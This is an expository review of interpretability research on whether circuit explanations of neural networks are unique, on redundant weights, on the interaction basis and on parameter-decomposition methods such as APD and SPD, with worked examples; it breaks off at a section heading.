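A language model has too many circuits to list, but finding two different circuits that explain the same behavior is enough to show that the explanation isn't unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such pairs in GPT-2, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". They used gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, then repeated the search with a penalty for choosing the same ones again. This gave one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289. Each achieved 100% accuracy with all other connections set to zero, but the two sets shared only 96 connections. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

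This shows that the network can be cut down in two very different ways, but not that it normally uses both sets of connections. When Chen and colleagues removed one set from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though over 90% of the other set remained. Choosing among some 32,000 connections is also a form of training, so the search may partly create the mechanism it finds.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, combined intervention with exhaustive search by studying only 12 neurons at a time. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a run on the first step alone, testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12. This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". Replacing all 12 activations switched the preferred answer for 28 combinations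 of model and question. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident of its original answer, which makes sense because many different small changes can reverse a narrow preference. Alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 less confident cases and four of the 13 more confident ones, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

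Different circuits don't always represent different mechanisms, though. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks from a set of interchangeable circuits. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not penalise overlap between circuits, so their result describes what an ordinary search returns and doesn't show how different the alternatives can be.

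Some narrower questions do have a unique answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to sentences like the one about Mary and John, with a high success rate required. In each of five models that differed only in their random start, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Some of the five models also needed three under a stricter success rate, so the answer depends on the threshold. The method also doesn't show how the heads compute the information they carry.

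### When analysts make different choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how some AI systems work, and such documents would be of little use if they depended on who wrote them. Mahale used GPT-2 small and the same type of sentence as Chen and colleagues, and varied seven choices: the search method, the way of disabling connections, the altered sentences used for comparison, the score, the size threshold, the wording of the prompt and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

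Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that passed the threshold. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. The most common statement, covering 41% of cases, attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next most common, covering 28%, attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

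| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Same score | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size, statement about layers only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, statement about layers only | 38.2% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from analysts choosing circuits of different sizes. Even among circuits of the same size, more than a quarter of pairs disagree about the layers, although they agree more than random circuits do.

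Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Makou and colleagues would suggest. Mahale measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and found a value of 0.015. Many of the circuits compared were poor explanations. A third had only ten connections, and the least accurate were about as accurate as guessing between the two names. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for large circuits with 95% accuracy, which suggests that they fail on different examples. The study is a preprint by one author and covers one model and one task.

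### What redundant weights add

The weights were fixed, so none of these competing explanations came from moving them along a free direction. The explanations would still compete if none of the weights were redundant.

Suppose a model answers yes when the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. Both weights are 1, and the data are (1, 2), (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Any small change to the weights alters the sum for some input, so λ is 1 and both weights are effective. But x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, so we can delete either weight without changing any answer. The model therefore has two circuits that share no weights, and each gives the right answer on every input.

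This is possible because the circuit test compares only the answers, while the behavioural loss compares exact outputs. A circuit test that compared exact outputs would remove this ambiguity, but not the one about neurons P and Q, because relabelling a neuron doesn't change any weight or output.

However, redundant weights can make the problem worse. Suppose two neurons copy an input x that is 0 or 1, the output is ux + vx, and the model answers yes when the output is above 0.5. At u = v = 1, either neuron is enough to produce the right answer. At u = 2 and v = 0, only the first neuron matters, and at u = 0 and v = 2, only the second does. The outputs are the same in all three cases because u + v is the same, so moving along this free direction changes which explanations are correct without changing what the model computes. If we merge the neurons into one with weight u + v, only one explanation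 remains. In this case, removing the redundancy has the effect Bushnaq and colleagues hope for.

Unused neurons also add competing explanations, though less interesting ones. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, a circuit can include it or leave it out, so each unused neuron at least doubles the number of working circuits, and ten multiply it by more than 1,000. A researcher can also assign such a neuron any role that fits its activations. Preferring smaller circuits removes these explanations, but not those from duplicate neurons.

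Neither Méloux and colleagues nor Mahale measured λ, so we can't tell directly from their counts whether it predicts the number of explanations. But we can estimate λ for the networks of Méloux and colleagues. Two input bits have only four combinations, so the behavioural loss of a network with one output depends on only four numbers, if we ignore any noise added to the inputs. If the weights can change each of these numbers independently, the effective parameter count is four at any width. With biases, a network has 15 parameters at width two and 51 at width five. The number of redundant parameters therefore rises from 11 to 47, while the median number of circuit interpretations rises from 38 to 910,000.

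The number of explanations falls as the number of tasks rises from one to four, even though the number of redundant parameters may stay the same. At width three, a network with n outputs has 21 + 4n parameters, of which up to 4n are effective. If all 4n are effective, 21 parameters are redundant for every n, but the redundant share falls from 84% to 57%. The share may therefore be a better guide to the number of explanations than the count of redundant parameters. But neither this trend nor the one with width proves that redundancy is responsible, because wider networks also contain more possible circuits, and extra tasks limit the roles that each neuron could have.

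The coefficient also can't explain differences between networks of the same size here. The two XOR networks described earlier would both have an effective parameter count of four, but they have 45,543 and 114,230 interpretations. A fair test would need a task with enough distinct inputs for λ to vary between networks, and networks still small enough to search exhaustively.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

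Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique as long as it predicts what a network will do and helps people control it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in terms of different quantities but make the same predictions. Philosophers also value mechanistic explanations for their practical use, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, count support for intervention among their key virtues.

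This reply is convincing when rival explanations agree about everything their users need to know, but many of the rivals found so far don't. In the network where A and B both copy the input, the explanation that A alone produces the output passes the usual circuit test. Someone who believed it would expect switching A off to stop the output, but B would keep it going. Similarly, in the model with inputs x₁ and x₂, the circuit containing only w₂ is right on all the data but outputs no for the new input (3, −1), where the full model outputs yes.

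Taking the practical standard seriously therefore requires stricter tests, which rule out many of the rivals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view and reaches a similar position. People may choose which questions an explanation should answer, but the network then determines which explanations answer them best. If several do equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. Those who believe a network implements one true algorithm need the same tests to show that the evidence supports only that algorithm.

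When explanations agree on every relevant intervention, researchers can reasonably pick the one that is easiest to use. Mahale's two most common statements don't yet meet that condition. An engineer who read that the behaviour came from early layers would modify a different part of GPT-2 than one who read that it came from late layers, and neither statement establishes that the corresponding modification would work.

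## Reparameterisation experiments: the interaction basis

If redundant weights make a network hard to interpret, rewriting the network without them should make it easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues designed the interaction basis to do this. It is a choice of coordinates for each layer's activations that leaves out directions the activations never use and directions that have no effect on the output. In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues then tested a version of it on two small networks and two language models.

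### Splitting the Hessian into two small matrices

If $a_j$ and $p_i$ are again the activations of one layer and the preactivations of the next, the behavioural Hessian for two weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{i'j'}$ between them is

$$H_{ij,i'j'} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_x a_j\,a_{j'}\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

In principle we could read the redundant directions off this matrix. But a layer that takes 768 inputs to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million weights, so its block of the Hessian has 2.4 million rows. Bushnaq and colleagues make two assumptions to avoid working with it. They assume that the activations and the gradients are independent, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages. They also assume that different layers are independent, so that the Hessian's entries for weights in different layers can be ignored. James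 Martens and Roger Grosse had already tested both assumptions in small networks and used them to approximate the Hessian cheaply. The result is

$$H_{ij,i'j'} \approx 2\,G_{jj'}K_{ii'},\qquad G_{jj'}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x a_j a_{j'},\qquad K_{ii'}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial p_{i'}}.$$

G is a Gram matrix of activations and K is a Gram matrix of gradients. They have only 768 and 3,072 rows. Each eigenvector of the approximate Hessian combines an eigenvector of G with one of K, and its eigenvalue is twice the product of their eigenvalues. A direction is therefore redundant if either the G eigenvalue or the K eigenvalue is zero.

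Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and a neuron in the next layer affects the output only on the other half, with a derivative of 1. The weight between them never affects the output, so its true curvature is zero, but the approximation gives 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

The second assumption hides redundancy that involves two layers. For the earlier loss (w₁w₂ − 4)² at the point (2, 2), all four entries of the Hessian are 8. One eigenvalue is zero because we can increase one weight and decrease the other while keeping their product, and so the loss, the same. If we ignore the two entries that link the layers, both eigenvalues are 8 and the free direction disappears.

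### Whitening, rotating and scaling

To choose coordinates for the activations, we need the gradients with respect to the activations themselves. Their Gram matrix is

$$M_{jj'}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial a_j}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial a_{j'}},$$

which equals $W^\top K W$. It also has an eigenvalue of zero for any direction that the weights W discard. The interaction basis makes G and M diagonal at the same time:

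1. Rotate the activations onto the eigenvectors of G, drop any with an eigenvalue of zero, and divide each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is called whitening. The new coordinates ã all have a mean square of 1, and the mean product of any two is zero.
2. Calculate M again in the coordinates ã, rotate onto its eigenvectors, and drop any with an eigenvalue of zero. The Gram matrix of the activations is now the identity, which no rotation changes, so this step doesn't undo the first.
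3. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue from step 2, so that directions with more effect on the output get larger values.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with mean squares of 4 and 1 and a mean product of zero, and the network's outputs are

$$f_1 = a_1 + 2a_2,\qquad f_2 = \tfrac12 a_1 - a_2.$$

Whitening gives ã₁ = a₁/2 and ã₂ = a₂, so f₁ = 2ã₁ + 2ã₂ and f₂ = ã₁ − ã₂. In these coordinates,

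$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has an eigenvalue of 8 in the direction (1, 1) and an eigenvalue of 2 in the direction (1, −1). Rotating and scaling gives

$$b_1=\sqrt8\cdot\frac{\tilde a_1+\tilde a_2}{\sqrt2}=a_1+2a_2,\qquad b_2=\sqrt2\cdot\frac{\tilde a_1-\tilde a_2}{\sqrt2}=\tfrac12a_1-a_2.$$

The new coordinates are the two outputs. Each neuron was connected to both outputs, but each new coordinate is connected to only one, so four connections become two.

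Principal component analysis (PCA), the obvious alternative, picks the directions in which the activations vary most, regardless of how the network uses those directions. Here it would leave a₁ and a₂ unchanged, with all four connections. If the network had only the output f₁, the second eigenvalue of M would be zero and the interaction basis would drop b₂, but PCA would still keep both directions.

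### Which way the last step scales

For step 3, Bushnaq and colleagues write the last factor in the main text of the theory paper in the same form as the whitening factor, which would mean dividing by the square root of the eigenvalue. In that paper's appendix, and in the companion paper's equations and pseudocode, the step multiplies by the square root instead.

Multiplication must be right. In the example, division would give f₁/8 and f₂/2, with mean squares of 1/8 and 1/2. The direction with the larger effect on the output would get the smaller values, which contradicts the stated purpose of the scaling. Multiplication and division drop the same directions and choose the same axes within a single layer. But the local version described below uses one layer's scaled variables to choose the previous layer's axes, so division would favour directions that feed the least important variables.

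### Why a linear change of a layer makes no difference

Suppose we replace a layer's activations $a$ with $Ra$, where $R$ is any invertible matrix, and replace the weights $W$ that multiply them with $WR^{-1}$. The network still computes the same function, and the interaction basis gives the same variables.

This is because whitening gives both versions of the activations the identity as their Gram matrix. Some matrix Q maps the old whitened activations ã to the new ones, Qã, whose Gram matrix is $QQ^\top$. Since this must be the identity, Q is a rotation or reflection. M therefore becomes $QMQ^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues as M, and each eigenvector v becomes Qv. The new coordinate for any input is (Qv)·(Qã), which equals the old coordinate, v·ã.

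PCA depends on how the neurons are scaled. If we multiply a₂ by 10 in the example and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the mean square of the second neuron's activation rises from 1 to 100, and the leading principal component switches from the first neuron to the second. The interaction basis still gives a₁ + 2a₂ and a₁/2 − a₂ in terms of the original activations.

The interaction basis addresses one kind of ambiguity described at the start, the choice of coordinates for vectors that have no privileged basis. Some ambiguity remains, because the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary and, if M has equal eigenvalues, any rotation among their eigenvectors is equally valid. In practice, nearly equal eigenvalues are also a problem, because a slightly different sample of data can then rotate the axes by a large angle.

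### Linear networks reduce to singular values

In a linear network, the method performs a singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a matrix into a rotation, a scaling of each axis and another rotation. Let $W'$ be the matrix that takes the whitened activations $\tilde a$ of the last hidden layer to the outputs, with SVD $W'=A\Sigma B^\top$. The Gram matrix of the outputs is $W'W'^\top=A\Sigma^2A^\top$, so the outputs' principal components are $A^\top W'\tilde a=\Sigma B^\top\tilde a$. For the hidden layer, $M=W'^\top W'=B\Sigma^2B^\top$, so its interaction basis is also $\Sigma B^\top\tilde a$.

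The two sets of variables are identical, and each hidden variable is connected to only one output variable, with a strength of 1. We can repeat the argument for each earlier layer, with the next layer's variables in place of the outputs. A linear network with widths of 768, 64 and 768 would therefore need at most 64 connections between adjacent layers, although its two matrices hold 98,304 weights. Most of those numbers are still needed to define the variables, because each variable in the outer layers combines up to 768 activations. A sparse graph is easier to interpret only if its variables are meaningful.

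### Redundancy that remains

The interaction basis stays the same if we mix two synchronized neurons as described earlier, because their activations change by an invertible matrix, but it doesn't use this freedom to remove connections. Neither Gram matrix records which neurons are on for the same inputs, so two synchronized neurons with different incoming weights still take up two dimensions, and the rotation can blend them with unsynchronized ones. In the earlier network with 44 weights, the basis would drop the dependent input and the unused neuron but not simplify the synchronized pair.

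It also doesn't account for free directions that arise when a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next are never on together, and it has to assign exactly one variable to each remaining dimension. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that dropping the two independence assumptions might require an overcomplete basis, which has more directions than the layer has dimensions.

### From a basis to an interaction graph

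The 2024 tests used the local interaction basis (LIB), which calculates M using the next layer's variables instead of the network's outputs. The calculation starts with the principal components of the final layer, without rescaling them, and works backwards. Each layer's variables are already scaled by importance, so a direction that affects only unimportant variables in the next layer gets a small eigenvalue. LIB also subtracts the mean from each activation first.

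Bushnaq and colleagues chose the local version because it takes less compute. On one network trained on modular addition, it needed 133 connections across the attention layer and 82 across the neurons, compared with 131 and 82 for the original. In the notes to their code, *rib (LIB)*, the developers call the version based on Jacobians "possibly correct" and report counterexamples to an older formula.

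The calculation takes a lot of compute in transformers because each token can depend on all the tokens before it, so a sequence of T tokens has about T² pairs to differentiate. M depends only on sums of squares of these derivatives, so the researchers give every token in the later layer a random sign, add the signed values, and differentiate the total once. When they square the result, the products of different tokens' derivatives average out to zero, leaving the sum of squares.

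Nobody has proven that LIB makes interactions sparse except in linear networks. The SVD of the Jacobian gives the sparsest interactions for a single input, but the Jacobian differs from input to input, and the same basis has to be used for every input. LIB therefore stacks the Jacobians for the whole dataset into one matrix and uses its singular vectors. The researchers describe this approach as a guess.

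They measure the strength of a connection with integrated gradients. For one input, they scale all the variables in a layer from zero up to their actual values and track how a variable in the next layer responds. The attribution to variable j is

$$A_{ij}=b_j\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial b_j}(\alpha b)\,d\alpha,$$

where $F_i$ gives variable i of the next layer. If $F=b_1b_2$ with b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 2, each variable receives an attribution of 3, and the two add up to the actual value of 6. The strength of the connection is the root mean square of the attribution over the dataset, because a plain average would let positive and negative values cancel. The variables and connections form an interaction graph.

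To test how many connections a network needs, the researchers remove them one by one, starting with the weakest. Removing the connection from j to i means running the next layer with j set to zero, keeping only the result for i, and taking every other variable from a normal run. They look for the largest number they can remove before accuracy or loss crosses a chosen threshold. This method can overstate the number needed if some strong connections don't matter.

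They then search the graph for modules with the Leiden algorithm, which groups variables so that connections within groups are stronger than chance would predict. Following the rule for modularity discussed earlier, they use the logarithm of each connection's strength, measured relative to the weakest connection the network needs.

All the tests compare LIB with PCA. PCA can already drop directions that the activations never use, so the comparison measures only what the gradients add. No test compares a network with redundancy to the same network without it, and the researchers never measured the learning coefficient or the effective parameter count.

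### Modular addition

The first test used five one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They differed only in their random initialisation, and all reached 100% accuracy. Such networks represent numbers on circles, so the researchers could describe each variable as a mixture of waves with different frequencies.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out activity that the network doesn't use. For each network, the researchers counted by hand how many of the first 25 variables in the layer between attention and the neurons had incoming connections but no outgoing ones. In total, they report about 14 for PCA and 3 for LIB, out of 125 each, though the PCA variables they list add up to 15. The difference was larger in the final layer, but they regard that as a trivial win because one could instead run PCA after the next matrix multiplication.

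The variables themselves were no easier to interpret. This table gives the number of leading variables in each network for which a single wave explains over 90% of the variance:

| Basis | Start 0 | Start 1 | Start 2 | Start 3 | Start 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 74 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 68 |

LIB's higher total comes entirely from the last network. In the other four, PCA is slightly ahead, by 63 to 61.

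To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but it needed fewer across the layer of neurons in only three. The module search also gave mixed results. The graph in the main text divides fairly neatly into groups with different frequencies, but the researchers picked the simplest of the five networks and tuned the algorithm's resolution for it. They conclude that the search doesn't work reliably.

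### Telling animals from vehicles

LIB did best on small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. These networks have two hidden layers of 60 neurons and an accuracy of 46.6% to 48.4%, only slightly above the 41% that logistic regression achieves on raw pixels. To keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, LIB needed fewer connections than PCA between every pair of layers and for every random start. In the most closely studied network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough, although 3,600 are possible between the two hidden layers.

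In each layer, a single direction captured most of the distinction between animals and vehicles. The researchers measured this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random animal scores higher than a random vehicle. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932, close to the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions. A researcher with labelled images could have trained a classifier to find such a direction, but LIB found it without being given this distinction.

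The label explained only 54% of the variance along this direction, so the rest could be noise or a second function. To find out which, the researchers replaced each image's value with the average for its true group, and accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They take this as evidence that the direction represents animals versus vehicles.

Some improvement is expected, though, because the correction uses the right answer. The network identifies the group correctly for 88.2% of images. If it did so for every image, and the remaining images were no harder than the others, its accuracy would be about 47.6/0.882 = 54%. The correction therefore gains about as much as giving the network each image's group would. This supports the claim that later layers use the direction to identify the group. It also suggests that the discarded variation was mostly noise, since losing a useful second function should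 have reduced the gain. A similar correction along the leading PCA directions would have shown how much of this is specific to LIB.

### GPT-2 small

The language models were GPT-2 small, with 85 million parameters and running vectors of 768 entries, and TinyStories-1M, with about a million parameters and trained on simple children's stories. In GPT-2, the first four LIB variables were easy to interpret because a token's position explained about 97% of their variance. One marks the first token, one grows steadily with position, and the other two rise and fall in waves. PCA found almost the same variables.

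Most of the rest had no clear meaning. One variable responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also to tokens that fit neither description. Another seemed to detect the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this didn't explain the inputs that activated it moderately. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples could easily have invented an explanation.

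The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections in either basis while keeping the loss within 0.1 of the original. Between two layers of 768 variables, that still leaves roughly 30,000 to 120,000 connections, and a rise of 0.1 in the loss already lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 10% on a typical token. LIB allowed slightly more removals than PCA in most layers of neurons and in some early attention layers, but the results were noisy. The researchers could make little sense of the graph beyond the role of position in attention, and they found no modules.

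LIB had a clearer numerical advantage on TinyStories-1M, where it was sparser than PCA in every attention layer and every layer of neurons. But it was no more useful for understanding the model.

### More features than dimensions?

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that LIB failed because language models store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is known as superposition. LIB allows at most one variable per dimension, so it would have to mix several features in each variable.

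This can go badly wrong, as in the earlier pentagon network, which stores five features in two numbers. If the features are equally common and equally strong, the pentagon's symmetry makes both Gram matrices multiples of the identity. All the eigenvalues are then equal, so any two perpendicular axes form a valid interaction basis, and each axis responds to at least four of the five features.

Superposition would therefore be enough to explain the failure, but a simpler case shows that it isn't necessary. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and holds two independent features, which vary by the same amount and affect separate variables in the next layer equally strongly. A basis with one feature per axis would be a good one, but LIB can't find it because both Gram matrices are again multiples of the identity. LIB uses only averages of products of two quantities, and here these are the same for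 every rotation of the axes. So its failure on GPT-2 is not evidence that no interpretable basis exists.

The researchers also mention finding sparse autoencoder features easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. The finding fits the superposition explanation, but these autoencoders differ from LIB in two ways. They allow more directions than dimensions, and they favour directions that are rarely active. Training one on GPT-2 with only 768 directions would help to separate the effects of these two differences.

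A shortage of data could explain part of the result. For GPT-2, the researchers calculated the gradients on only 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens, which took about 24 hours of processor time. For TinyStories-1M, they used 50,000 sequences and saw a more consistent gain in sparsity. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because they thought even removing 90% of the connections instead of 80% wouldn't change how anyone studies the model. The variables in TinyStories-1M were still hard to interpret, which supports this view.

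A reader commenting on *The Local Interaction Basis*, Apollo Research's summary of both papers, proposed another cause. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes to its scores have almost no effect, so the gradients could miss an important connection. Another commenter doubted this, because calculating the gradients along a whole path from a baseline had given similar results, and thought overcomplete features were a better explanation.

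GPT-2 may also contain little of the redundancy that LIB can remove. The running vectors measured in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* had an effective rank of about 90% of their width, and if GPT-2 is similar, few of its directions are unused. Most of its redundancy could then be of kinds that LIB doesn't remove. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against LIB than against the conjecture that a network without redundancy would be easier to interpret. But it also doesn't support the conjecture in the models where support would matter most.

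The pentagon network has more features than dimensions, which is superposition. Four of its parameters are redundant, so it also has fewer effective parameters than weights, as singular learning theory describes. The two ideas are therefore compatible, although another reader saw a tension between them.

### Jacobian methods since 2024

Later work still uses gradients to choose directions but allows more variables than dimensions. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one overcomplete dictionary for a component's inputs and another for its outputs, with a penalty that makes the Jacobian between them sparse. The Jacobians were much sparser than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and much sparser in trained language models than in transformers with random weights, a control that the LIB tests lacked. This suggests that sparse interactions come partly from training, not only from the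 method.

These dictionaries aren't unique in the way the interaction basis is. They are trained with a penalty rather than computed by solving an eigenvalue problem, so the invariance proof doesn't apply to them, and a researcher has to choose the dictionary size and penalty strength.

*Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the Jacobian earlier, before training a sparse autoencoder. It takes the SVD of an averaged Jacobian, divides the singular directions into a "live" space with large singular values and a "quiet" space with small ones, and uses this split to emphasise the directions with more downstream effect. It averages the derivatives themselves, whereas LIB averages their squares. If a direction raises an output on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the other half, its average derivative is zero and it may be placed in the quiet space, but its effects do not cancel in LIB.

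A third approach lets the basis vary with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates a "detached" Jacobian, which treats the network as a linear map for one particular input, and translates its leading singular vectors into words. For a prompt about a bridge, the vectors from Llama 3.1 8B progressed from general words for bridges to places in San Francisco and finally to "Golden". The vectors from early layers were unintelligible. The SVD is guaranteed to give the sparsest interactions in this linear setting, but each explanation applies to only one prompt.

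Bushnaq and some of his co-authors turned instead to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan (2025) interviewed Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research, about an early version of the method.

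## Decomposition experiments: splitting the weights instead of the activations

A weight that matters for the dataset as a whole may do nothing on most inputs. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its data are the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing either weight changes an output, so λ is 1 and neither weight is redundant. But w₂ is free to change without affecting the output on the first input, as is w₁ on the second. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) similarly expect a large network with many free directions on all its training data to have even more on a subset.

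The behavioural Hessian supports this, because a direction that is flat on the whole dataset is flat on every input, while a direction that is flat on one input can be steep on another. On any single input, a network with a million weights and ten outputs has at least 999,990 directions that don't affect the outputs to first order. These directions usually differ between inputs, so listing them for one input reveals little about the network.

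Parameter decomposition looks for one set of components that works for all inputs, with most of them redundant on each input. Unlike the interaction basis, which failed on GPT-2 small, it allows more components than a layer has dimensions.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD treats all the weights as one long vector θ* and writes it as a sum of components, each as long as θ* itself. It trains the components with three losses:

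1. Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between θ* and the sum of the components.
2. Minimality measures how well a few components can replace the whole network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It adds up the top k components, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and compares the output with the original.
3. Simplicity penalises each active component by $\sum \sigma^p$, where the sum runs over the singular values σ of its matrices in every layer and p is between 0 and 1. For small p, every non-zero singular value counts as about 1, so the penalty is close to the total rank.

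Without the simplicity loss, the whole network could be a single component that is active on every input.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One was a version of the pentagon network with five features and two hidden dimensions. Its weight matrix has five columns, one for each feature's arrow. When only one feature is active, only its column matters much, so there should be five components with one column each. An SVD of this matrix gives at most two components, but APD found all five. The recovered columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true ones, but were about 11% too short.

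Another network had to calculate xᵢ + max(0, xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, which forced the functions to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues removed half of the components, the output barely changed if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they didn't. Some components also partly computed a second function. This happened more often when the researchers divided the 50 neurons between two layers, although APD still found components that spanned both.

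APD is impractical for larger networks because each component takes up as much memory as the network. It also needs a good value for k, the number of active components, which researchers don't normally know in advance. Even the pentagon required a special version of the attribution step.

The simplicity loss also has a conceptual problem. It measures rank separately in each layer, so a mechanism can seem more complex just because it spans two layers. Braun and colleagues speculate that a variant of Wang and colleagues' refined LLC could measure simplicity without favouring mechanisms contained in a single layer.

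### Decomposing gradients and curvature

Chrisman and colleagues introduce local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), which decomposes gradients instead of the weights themselves. Each gradient measures how the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs, the second chosen at random, changes with each weight. The method uses this difference because the gradient of the behavioural loss is zero at the original weights for every input. L3D learns a set of directions in weight space, a few of which are enough to approximate each gradient.

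On the five-feature pentagon, L3D found five directions almost parallel to the true arrows. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. Moving the weights along one of the directions mainly changed the network's outputs on inputs containing the corresponding feature. The directions don't have to add up to the original weights, so L3D can't determine their sign. Gradients also describe only small changes, and Chrisman and colleagues found it harder to switch off a computation completely in networks with more complicated loss landscapes. They describe their results on a transformer and an image network as preliminary.

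Curvature can also be used to split weights. Chrisman and colleagues cite an earlier method by Michael Matena and Colin Raffel for finding the main directions in the Fisher information of individual inputs. Averaging the curvature over the dataset first would take less compute. The approximation behind the interaction basis makes this easy, because it treats the curvature in each direction as the product of an activation term and a gradient term.

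Averaging curvature over the data separates common computations from rare ones. Suppose a direction has a curvature of 1 on the inputs that use it. Its average curvature is 1 if every input uses it, but 0.000001 if it is used only to recall a memorised phrase that makes up a millionth of the data. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised phrases before widely used skills, but it would also remove general skills that few inputs use. Like the interaction basis, this method couldn't separate directions with equal eigenvalues, such as those for two equally common phrases. Separating them requires information about which inputs use which weights.

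### Stochastic parameter decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed several of APD's practical obstacles. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces of the form $uv^\top$. Each piece takes the dot product of the layer's input with $v$ and outputs $u$ scaled by the result. For a 768 by 768 matrix, storing a piece takes 1,536 numbers, while storing a full matrix takes 589,824. Researchers can then group pieces that are always active together into larger components.

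SPD also replaces the fixed number k. A small trained network predicts an importance g for each piece on each input, from 0 to 1. SPD multiplies the piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and trains the pieces and predictions so that the output still matches the original. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty on g keeps as many pieces as possible removable.

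The random factors rule out decompositions that are only lookup tables. Without them, one could invent a separate component for each input that produces the right output on that input, and add a leftover component to make the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would be faithful and use only one component per input. With random factors, the components for other inputs are also partly switched on, which disrupts the output.

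On the pentagon network, the recovered columns had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true columns and were less than 1% too short. Bushnaq and colleagues then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the network's two layers. SPD found the expected seven pieces in this modified network, five for the features and two for the identity matrix, whereas APD failed. SPD also decomposed a network that spread 102 functions over three layers, but its results on multi-layer networks depended on the random seed.

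The two methods disagreed about the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. APD split the matrix between the neurons and the output into 100 components, roughly one for each function. SPD found a single component of rank 50 that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k.

When the penalty on importance was too strong, however, SPD also split the matrix into about one piece per function, as APD had, but it then reproduced the output less accurately. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues report that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped the factors m from becoming slightly negative. The two answers were therefore not equally good explanations, but showing this took a more careful method.

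### A four-layer language model

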